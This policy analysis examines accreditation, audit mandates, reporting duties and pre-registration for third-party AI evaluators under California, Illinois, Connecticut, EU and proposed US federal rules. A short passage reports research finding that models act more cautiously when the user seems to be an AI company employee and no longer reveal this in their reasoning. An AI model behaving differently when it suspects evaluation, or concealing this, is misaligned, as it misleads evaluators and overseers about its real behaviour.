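Legislators do not use these words consistently either, so the name of a scheme is a poor guide to what it does.

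| Scheme | Status | What it amounts to | Can an evaluator work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Accreditation | Yes |
| California's AB 1405 | Law; applies from January 2029 | Registration with the force of a licence | Not on audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law; runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Accreditation for up to five organisations | Yes |
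| Ohio's HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Accreditation, though the bill calls it a licence | Yes |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | A licence | Not on the assessments that the bill would require |
| The UK's assurance roadmap | Government policy since 2025 | Groundwork for certifying people | Yes |

### California's two laws

California enacted both of its laws in September 2026. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law. That would probably include checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it has to publish, but not running a 200-question test about failed laboratory experiments for a developer that only wants to know the score.

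Auditors do not have to pass an exam to register. An auditor describes its services in up to 500 words, lists any accreditations it holds, and supplies a written procedure that gives its standards and the basis for its claims about accuracy. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor.

The main requirements apply once the auditor starts work. Its team must have the skills for the particular audit, and it may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the matter under audit as an employee of the audited company. Nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the company during that time. An earlier draft would also have banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that ban.

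The law treats accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its independence rules and most of its reporting rules. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against accountants. This avoids duplication, but accountants' professional standards were not designed for testing AI models.

SB 813 is voluntary and more demanding. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. (The deadline binds the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the evaluators' deadline.) The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants also propose the benchmarks and methods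 they would use. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, but those that do may pay them market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

An earlier version of SB 813 would also have created a seven-member state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and directs the agency to draw on existing standards. That is probably wise, but California will have to judge evaluators before anyone has settled what they should test for.

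### Connecticut, Ohio and the UK

Sources disagree about which bill created Connecticut's pilot because legislators moved it between bills. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that HB 5222 replaced a similar section of SB 5. The pilot is now section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

In Connecticut, each applicant chooses the risks it will check for, then proposes an acceptable level of each risk and a way to measure it. Fathom, which promotes this approach and sponsored SB 813, quotes the law professor Gillian Hadfield as saying that government sets the safety outcomes, but in Connecticut the applicants propose them. Two approved organisations could therefore hold similar AI models to different limits, and officials will have to decide whether each proposal is strict enough without a common standard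 to compare it with. A policy institute will evaluate the pilot, which should be useful, but a study of at most five organisations is unlikely to show whether accreditation improved evaluations.

As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, Ohio's bill would let the attorney general recognise organisations that are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous enough methods for the risks they choose to assess. The attorney general could withdraw recognition if those methods became obsolete, which is sensible because leading developers release a new model about every two months.

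The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, starts with individual professionals. It plans a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support a scheme for certifying or registering them. The government left the accreditation of organisations for later because an accreditor needs agreed standards to assess them against, and AI assurance has few. This order should suit new evaluators, since certified professionals who leave a consultancy to start their own organisation keep their certificates. But a personal certificate doesn't show whether the new organisation can keep a developer's model secure or who funds it.

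### Can anyone test an evaluator's competence?

Accreditation is useful only if an accreditor can test evaluators' competence, valid methods exist to test it against, small evaluators can afford the process, and buyers care about the result. Each condition is open to doubt in AI evaluation.

Forensic laboratories test their analysts with samples whose correct results the test organiser already knows. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for AI evaluators, sometimes hidden among their ordinary work. An accreditor, like a forum, could also give applicants an openly available model with a planted flaw, which would not require a developer's permission.

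Testing applicants on a single planted flaw would be unreliable. Suppose a strong team finds 90% of planted flaws and a weak team finds 60%. The weak team would pass a single-flaw test 60% of the time. If the accreditor plants five flaws and requires applicants to find at least four, the strong team would pass about 92% of the time and the weak team about 34%, assuming that finding one flaw does not make the others easier to find. The five-flaw test requires five altered models and much more time from both the accreditor and the applicants.

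Some parts of competence are harder to test in an exam. An evaluator may have to interview a developer's staff, judge whether their answers fit the records, and recognise when the evidence does not support any conclusion. It also has to be willing to report a finding even if it may lose the next contract as a result. Applicants have a strong incentive to be candid when they know the accreditor is watching, so hidden tests are probably the only useful way to examine this willingness, and even they cannot easily reproduce the pressure from a real client.

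### What ISO standards can assess now

An accreditor also needs standards to assess applicants against. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found through interviews in July 2025 that AI assurance had no universally accepted standards and no agreement on who should write them, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to write them.

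ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, would suit some AI evaluations better than others. An accreditor who uses it checks, among other things, that a laboratory trains its staff, keeps good records, estimates uncertainty and validates its methods. Many of these checks would work for the biosecurity evaluator's 200 questions. An assessor could rerun the test, compare the automated marking with the biologists', and look for a confidence interval in the report. The standard would be much harder to apply to red-teaming, where good testers change their approach as they learn and two competent teams may find different flaws.

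Kalkar and colleagues point out that applying a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion, so even a well-run test may not be valid. Other fields check validity separately. US nuclear regulators, for example, expect companies to compare their computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

The biosecurity evaluator could check its questions with a human uplift study, but a small organisation could hardly afford one just to become accredited. A public body should pay for such studies and publish the results, so that every applicant can use the tests they validate.

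ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records it uses to run its AI work. Accreditors can apply this standard today, and auditors have long experience with management systems in other fields. But certification is evidence of orderly procedures, and a developer with orderly procedures may still release a dangerous model. A buyer who sees the word "accredited" on both a management system audit and a model evaluation could easily miss the difference.

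### Staged designation

Kalkar and colleagues accept that neither the standards nor the institutions for testing evaluators fully exist yet. They propose that an accreditor start with what it can verify now, which is technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant subject, and documented quality management. Once researchers had validated methods for a particular risk, the accreditor would add a requirement that evaluators use them.

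The accreditor would adjust its requirements to the evaluator's size. A small biosecurity evaluator might need written protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest, while a large consultancy might need a compliance department. Each evaluator would be accredited only for a stated kind of work, so one accredited to assess AI tutors could not automatically test a model's hacking abilities. Several small evaluators could also qualify together if one of them took responsibility for the whole job.

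The accreditor would keep checking the evaluator's work by examining a random selection of engagements, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. It could accept the work, ask for corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis or testing at its own expense. One with serious or repeated problems would get no new assignments until the accreditor had reviewed its status.

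These later checks are the best part of the proposal because they are based on actual evaluations. The entry requirements are weaker because an accreditor would mostly read CVs and procedures in the first stage, and large consultancies tend to have impressive ones. Buyers might also take an early designation to mean more than it does. To limit both problems, early designations could expire after a year or two, and every report could state what the accreditor had checked.

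Kalkar and colleagues would bar the accreditor from conducting evaluations, because it would then be supervising its own competitors. The Great American AI Act, however, would assign both accreditation and evaluation to the government's own testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI). A private nonprofit could instead accredit evaluators using published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals, as ABET does for American engineering degrees.

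### What accreditation costs a small evaluator

Suppose accreditation costs the biosecurity evaluator $150,000 in staff time, security reviews, tests and fees. Its expected costs rise from $350,000 to $500,000, so it now needs a 25% chance of winning its $2 million of work to break even, but it has only a 20% chance. Unless accreditation raises that chance to at least 25%, the evaluator should stay out of the market, even if it would pass easily.

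The length of the accreditation also matters. If it lasts three years and the evaluator can seek similar work each year, it costs $50,000 a year and the evaluator needs only a 20% chance of winning the work, which it only just has. But it would still have to pay the full $150,000 before its first contract. A consultancy with 30 AI contracts would pay $5,000 per contract for the same accreditation.

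The extra five percentage points could come from new clients or from a competitor dropping out. Suppose five equally good evaluators compete for one contract, so each has a 20% chance. If the client starts to require accreditation and one evaluator cannot afford it, the other four each have a 25% chance. That is just enough to cover their costs, even though accreditation has created no new work.

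The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to administer. The final law lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If that estimate still held and fees covered the full cost, 500 auditors would each pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year, while 50 would each pay $100,000 to $200,000. The agency may well charge much less, but any scheme for a small profession has to spread its fixed costs over few members.

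The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024 that overly strict credentials could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators". It also suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be a more important check on quality than credentials. A government that wants both credentials and enough evaluators could pay part of the cost of accreditation. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly committee quotes, proposes exploring a licensing system for evaluators together with funding for organisations that want to become evaluators. A $75,000 grant would lower the chance the biosecurity evaluator needs to break even from 25% to 21.25%, close to the chance it already has.

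### Small audit firms after Sarbanes-Oxley

Accounting provides better evidence on what happens when official recognition becomes compulsory. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required firms that audit US public companies to register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public-company clients then left the market.

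The auditors who left were worse on average than those who stayed. They were more likely to have avoided inspections or broken the PCAOB's rules, and reviewers had found more serious problems in their work. The auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, which DeFond and Lennox treat as a sign of better auditing. They conclude that inspections improved quality partly by giving bad auditors a reason to leave.

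So a fall in the number of evaluators is not necessarily a loss. But American public companies had many other auditors to choose from, whereas frontier developers have very few evaluators. If accreditation drove out two of the three teams able to test for biological weapons, developers would have nobody to check the remaining team's work. It also matters why evaluators leave, because inspections are most likely to drive out bad auditors, while a flat fee is most likely to drive out small ones, regardless of quality.

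### Medical-device inspectors in Europe

The European Union's regulation of medical devices shows how a stricter scheme can cause a shortage of inspectors even when many eventually qualify. Before a manufacturer can sell most of the riskier devices, a private organisation called a notified body has to assess them. A regulation that took effect in May 2021 made these bodies reapply under tougher rules. More than 50 had worked under the older directives, but only about 20 had their new designation when it took effect. Britain's departure from the EU accounted for a small part of the fall.

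Manufacturers faced long waits, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to around 50. The case is documented, but there is no comparison to show whether the tougher rules improved inspections.

A similar delay would be more serious for AI evaluation, because several generations of models could appear before the accreditor had processed its applications. A government could avoid much of the problem by letting evaluators keep working while their applications are pending. It should also wait until enough evaluators have qualified before requiring accreditation for any work.

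### Whether buyers care about the mark

Accreditation does little for METR, which developers already know. It should help good teams without contacts the most, but only if developers or their customers prefer accredited evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees doubted that market demand would be enough without regulation and legal liability. One, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought compulsory audits were the simplest way to build the profession.

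Legislators have offered some smaller incentives. If someone sues a developer in California over harm from its model, an audit that follows the standards identified under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut also gives companies that pass verification some help in civil cases. Illinois law requires developers to be audited from 2028, but the state has no body to decide which auditors are competent, so developers there might look for auditors with California's designation.

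Accreditation would depend almost entirely on voluntary buyers in countries that do not legally require developers to have their general-purpose models evaluated. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found no such requirement in any of those outside the EU.

Accreditation might also create demand indirectly by removing a reason to oppose compulsory audits. California legislators had repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills and then removed them. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations said that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding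 who could conduct audits. The committee may have given too much weight to the opponents' stated reasons, since the Chamber later took an oppose-unless-amended position on SB 813, which would have created such a framework.

Some audit firms want clearer qualifications too. The White House accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so Desai, of Schellman, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Schellman sells accredited assurance, so these rules would probably bring it customers and exclude some of its competitors.

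Desai's argument still deserves attention, partly because it does not entirely favour firms like hers. She writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. This supports accrediting evaluators for specific kinds of work. It also suggests that California's special treatment of accountants places a little too much trust in them.

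Voluntary accreditation would probably help a few skilled but unknown evaluators enter the field, as long as the price stayed low. This prediction is based only on reasoning. If accreditation became compulsory, small evaluators would probably leave. Researchers have measured a similar effect in another field.

### Accredited but lenient

Accreditation is better suited to excluding incompetent evaluators than to making competent ones report honestly. The auditors who made up pollution readings in Gujarat were certified, and the New York garages that passed more cars when they had competitors nearby were licensed by the state. Both depended on their customers for future work. California's designated organisations could be in the same position, because SB 813 lets developers choose and pay them.

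Accreditation should therefore improve quality more when someone other than the developer assigns the work, or when the accreditor regularly inspects finished evaluations. Measured evidence from other fields supports both measures, with the Gujarat experiment supporting independent assignment and DeFond and Lennox's findings supporting inspections. There is no comparable evidence for only checking an evaluator's qualifications at the start.

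AB 1405 includes one useful protection for whistleblowers. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting suspected violations of the law to the attorney general, the labour commissioner or the new register, or retaliate against those who do. If a manager at the biosecurity evaluator told staff to leave a failed test out of a covered audit, the staff could report it, though in a very small organisation the manager could probably guess who had done so.

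### What the accreditor sees

A government that accredits evaluators learns about their staff, methods and funding, but not necessarily about the models they test. Under SB 813, designated organisations send the agency and the state legislature a yearly summary of their methods and of any changes in funding that affect their independence. They do not have to report their findings. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company and keeps the supporting documents for ten years. The agency may ask for information when it investigates a complaint, but it does not automatically receive every report.

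Officials would learn much more from the random inspections that Kalkar and colleagues propose, because inspectors would see complete evaluations even when nobody had complained. The government would still need legal authority to act against a dangerous model. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed lacked the power to act on its findings. California's two laws and the survey findings are documented, but any gain in oversight from inspections is inferred from how inspections work in accounting.

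AB 1405 already requires auditors to tell the audited company about any serious gaps in the evidence or access they had. California could make its register more useful at little cost by also collecting those statements each year. Officials could then see when several auditors had failed to get the same kind of evidence from the same developer.

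## Legal duties to be evaluated and to report the results

An accredited evaluator may still find no customers, because in most places a developer can decline to hire one. A law can take that choice away. Legislators often combine several duties in one bill, but three of them affect evaluators quite differently:

- Self-evaluation: the developer has to run specified tests on its own model.
- Outside evaluation: the developer has to let an outside organisation examine its model or its safety practices.
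- Reporting: the developer has to tell the government or the public what it tested and what it found.

A legislature may worry that a new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the law requires self-evaluation, the developer's own biologists do the work and the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator gains nothing. If it requires outside evaluation, the developer has to hire an evaluator, but not necessarily one with expertise in biology. If it requires only reporting, a developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by reporting that it used none.

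The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their own general-purpose models if these pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. Self-evaluation is the easiest duty to introduce because developers already have the staff and access to the models. It should make careless developers test more. But it brings in no new evaluators, and the developers' conflict of interest remains unless someone else can repeat the tests. These judgements are based on reasoning alone.

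### Who must let outsiders in

Illinois has the only US state law that requires frontier developers to pay for an outside audit. Two federal proposals would go further, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers that sign it to get outside evaluations.

| Rules | Who has to comply | What the outsider does | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Audits compliance with the state's safety rules every year | From January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
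| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Audits compliance with the developer's own safety framework every year | From one year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Does the same audit; a licensed IVO also assesses whether the safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months | IVO assessment from one year after the government licenses an IVO with spare capacity | $1 million per violation per day |
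| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | A licensed IVO checks compliance and whether the safeguards are adequate | Safety framework due one year after enactment | $1 million a day for breaking the transparency rules |
| EU Code (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Tests the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Before release | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

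The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess those risks. An auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework and whether its internal controls work, but does not test the model. If a developer promises an outside biology test before every release, the auditor should notice when a test is missing. The audit is easier to pass if the developer promises less.

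The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can forbid copying and make the auditor read documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the same version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask to see more, they are still entitled only to a redacted copy.

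The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the threshold. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, it would be cheaper to skip the first audit and pay the fine, though the bad publicity might well cost more.

### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is much like the one in Illinois. The Act's IVO assessment is far more demanding but applies to very few companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five in the top tier. Kalkar and colleagues describe the six-monthly assessment as a duty of all large frontier developers, but the bill requires it only of the very large ones.

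In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording first. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the plan is sufficient. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. The IVO must also report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding.

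Officials could read the unredacted reports, challenge redactions in the public versions, and order another assessment to check the first. If an IVO thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

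The June discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had only one tier. According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report to the government's testing centre. The draft would license an IVO only if its plan was adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, from biological weapons to models that escape control, so the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator could not have qualified alone. The FRONTIER Act drops that wording and expressly lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists.

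Neither proposal is law. The FRONTIER Act was still before a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2026. It would override state laws on the same subjects, including the Illinois audit. An evaluator deciding whether to hire staff for 2028 therefore doesn't know which audit to prepare for.

### The EU Code's exceptions

Of these rules, only the EU Code includes an explicit commitment to have outsiders test the model itself. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test for each systemic risk, and to give them enough access, information and time. There are two exceptions to this commitment. The first is for a model that is about as safe as one that has already been through the whole process. The second is for a developer that starts looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still finds nobody qualified. It may then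 release the model without an outside evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is one way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance another way. Even a signatory has some discretion, because it makes the first judgement about whether an applicant is qualified. If the biosecurity evaluator applied through the public call and the developer rejected it, the evaluator would have no obvious way to appeal.

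None of these rules sets a score that a model must reach before release. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, which Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, warned that evaluations lose credibility if they keep producing alarming results and nothing happens. Opponents can later point to an earlier model that worried evaluators but did no harm. A legal duty to test without a duty to respond could make that problem worse, though the FRONTIER Act at least gives officials the power to respond.

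### How guaranteed demand could help newcomers

A mandate should raise an evaluator's expected income and chance of finding work. It could also make banks more willing to lend and donors more willing to give, since they can see that evaluators will have customers.

The type of work matters as much as the amount. In Illinois, an auditor needs experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier safety, but it will mostly compare a developer's records with its promises. Large audit firms already do similar work, so the biosecurity evaluator is more likely to get a small part of the job as one of the auditor's outside experts.

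The FRONTIER Act's subcontracting rule could help the biosecurity evaluator more. Suppose five very large developers each hire an IVO, and each IVO pays an outside biology team $500,000 after direct costs. If five equally good teams share these contracts, each can expect $500,000, which is more than the biosecurity evaluator's $350,000 in costs. But if four of the IVOs use their own biologists, only one contract is left. Each team's expected income then drops to $100,000, and the biosecurity evaluator doesn't enter the market.

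New evaluators also need demand for their work to last. The June draft's transparency rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, and the first safety frameworks would be due at the end of the first year. Evaluators could count on only about two years of work checking compliance with those frameworks, which may be too short to recover the cost of training staff.

Such work tends to go to large firms, as it has under the Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the platforms choose the auditor. In the first round, published in late 2024, most of the work went to the four biggest accounting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, a large consultancy, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a young company that specialises in AI audits.

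The mandate brought in at least one small specialist, but the largest clients went to established firms. This was a broad audit of legal compliance, which suits accountants better than a test for biological weapons would. A mandate for outside evaluation will probably increase the amount of work a lot, but the number of new evaluators by less. The evidence grade is "documented cases only" because nobody has compared market entry with and without the European duty.

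### When there are too few evaluators

When a mandate takes effect, there may be too few trained experts to meet the demand it creates. The rules handle such a shortage differently. The EU Code excuses a developer that has searched properly for an evaluator but not found one. The FRONTIER Act delays the IVO duty until the government has licensed an IVO that can take on work. Illinois has no exception for a shortage, but its legislators allowed more time. Capitol News Illinois reports that they moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditor's qualifications after Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns.

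The FRONTIER Act's delay does not ensure that there will be enough IVOs for every developer. The one-year clock starts once a single IVO has capacity for a single engagement, but when it ends, about five developers would each need an engagement. Together they would need at least ten reports a year. If a continuing assessment of one developer took 20 people, five would take 100, a large share of the few hundred people in the field. Many of those people do research that nobody else would do.

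In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. If so, 20 may be too few. He also wants auditors to talk to staff. He says that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

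When evaluators are scarce, they can raise their prices, which would eventually attract new evaluators. They can also take on more work than they can do well. A developer facing a deadline may accept a shallow report, and officials may accept it too because they would otherwise have no report. Legislators can instead extend the deadline, as the EU did when it had too few medical-device inspectors.

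### New York City's hiring audits

The best evidence on an AI audit mandate comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

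The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the figures, but not to reach 0.8.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret that narrowly. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can decide, without telling anyone, that its tool is outside the law.

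Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the published documents of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with nothing on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or is ignoring its duty. They called this "null compliance".

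Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law had never covered it. The published audits therefore provide little information about the tools that most needed an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

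In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

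Local Law 144 thus created much less demand for auditors than its wording suggested. Most employers could avoid it, and the rest had little reason to fear penalties. A mandate for frontier AI would avoid some of these problems because there are only a handful of developers to monitor. Illinois uses thresholds for computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than the meaning of "substantially assist". It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and publishes a list of those that have filed.

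### The cheapest pass

Under all these rules, the developer chooses its evaluator and normally pays it, so the developer may look for the cheapest report that satisfies the law. Laws also guaranteed work for New York's garages and Gujarat's auditors, but strict inspectors could still lose customers to lenient ones.

Legislators have included some protections. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other. The law does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether an audit firm could also hold a large consulting contract with the developer. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a repeat assessment. Unlike Gujarat's back-checks, repeats would happen only when officials chose, and the bill would not require a different IVO to do them.

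A mandate should improve evaluation quality at developers that have hardly any outside evaluation today. At other developers, it could turn careful voluntary work into a routine search for an acceptable report. This danger has been measured in another field, and it exists whenever developers choose and pay the evaluator. The evidence is much stronger for a mandate that also has an intermediary assign the work.

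The FRONTIER Act would improve government oversight more than the Illinois law, because federal officials would receive complete reports and could act on them. Illinois officials will learn whether an auditor found a developer compliant, but may not see the evidence. The contents of both texts are well documented, but how much officials would learn is only an inference.

### Whether mandates come too early

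The main objection to mandates is that nobody yet knows how to do the required work well. The Center for Democracy and Technology also says there is little expert agreement on which risks matter most and how they might arise. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The biosecurity evaluator might estimate how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, but it has no accepted method for weighing that danger against the benefit of faster drug research.

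Evaluation is also harder when models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports research by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account could get a slightly better impression of a model than the public would. Newer models also no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have identified the user.

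A law passed too early could also entrench a poor evaluation method. Auditors would train staff in it, and developers would build procedures around it, so both would have reasons to oppose a better one. Kalkar and colleagues warn that "momentum is outpacing design". Virginia was more cautious in April 2026 and asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful there.

Supporters of mandates reply that demand for evaluations leads firms to train evaluators. Few firms will train them for customers who may never appear, so a government that waits for enough evaluators could wait for years. Demand can also start before the deadline. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. That would give auditors some practice while mistakes have smaller consequences.

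Some of the people who make this argument stand to benefit from it. Leicht pointed out that many evaluators shared funders with the policy groups lobbying for evaluation laws. Even so, the accounting firms that took on the European platform audits are evidence that companies build teams when a law creates customers.

A legal duty to be evaluated builds capacity only for the kind of evaluation the law requires. Compliance audits, for example, train people to check records rather than build harder tests. A government can reasonably require these audits soon, as Illinois has, because auditors broadly know how to do them. It should require outside judgements about catastrophic risk only where researchers have validated a method, and fund research where they have not. It can require reporting immediately, because reporting needs no outside evaluators. These recommendations are based on reasoning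 rather than empirical evidence.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats these two laws and the Illinois law as following a common template. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

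| Rules | What the developer discloses about its models | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public report at release, with a summary of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
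| EU Code | Detailed model report to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines under the AI Act |

In California, a large developer also sends the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally. Without these summaries, officials might hear nothing about the most capable models until their release.

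The EU's model reports are more useful to an official who wants to check an evaluation. The developer must explain how it tested the model, what the limits of its tests are, and why it considers the risk acceptable. It must also provide samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. It must explain why it chose those evaluators or justify not using any. An official could notice that one developer had cited a shortage of qualified biology evaluators while a rival was using two.

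Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the new audit duty with these laws, which rely mostly on documents that developers write themselves. A false report is illegal, but officials need some way to detect it. An accurate short summary can also omit the detail that an evaluator would have thought most important.

Reporting probably does little for new evaluators, since a developer can name the same familiar evaluator every time. It might embarrass a developer that has to report, release after release, that nobody from outside tested its model, and it lets new evaluators see which risks developers are neglecting and offer to test for them. This assessment is based on reasoning alone.

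### Registering evaluations before running them

A duty to report results still lets a developer choose which tests count as official. Suppose a model is dangerous, but each test has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is safe. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one suggests the model is safe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could then base its report on that test.

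Registration would make this harder. Before testing begins, the developer or evaluator would send a registry the question, the model version, the method and the result that would cause concern. Whoever registered a test would then have to report on it, even if they abandoned it. This goes further than the state laws, which require only summaries after the work is done.

Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not yet have to register their main outcome in advance, reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration makes it hard to replace the announced outcome with a more flattering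 one, but it may not explain the whole difference, because treatments and standards of care also changed over those years.

Registration would suit the biosecurity evaluator's 200 questions well but would be awkward for red-teaming, where testers have to follow up surprises. Red-teamers could register their aim and the time allowed, then label anything else they found as exploratory. The registry would have to stay confidential until the tests were over, because otherwise developers would know which questions to train for. The forms would take a small evaluator some time, but far less than accreditation.

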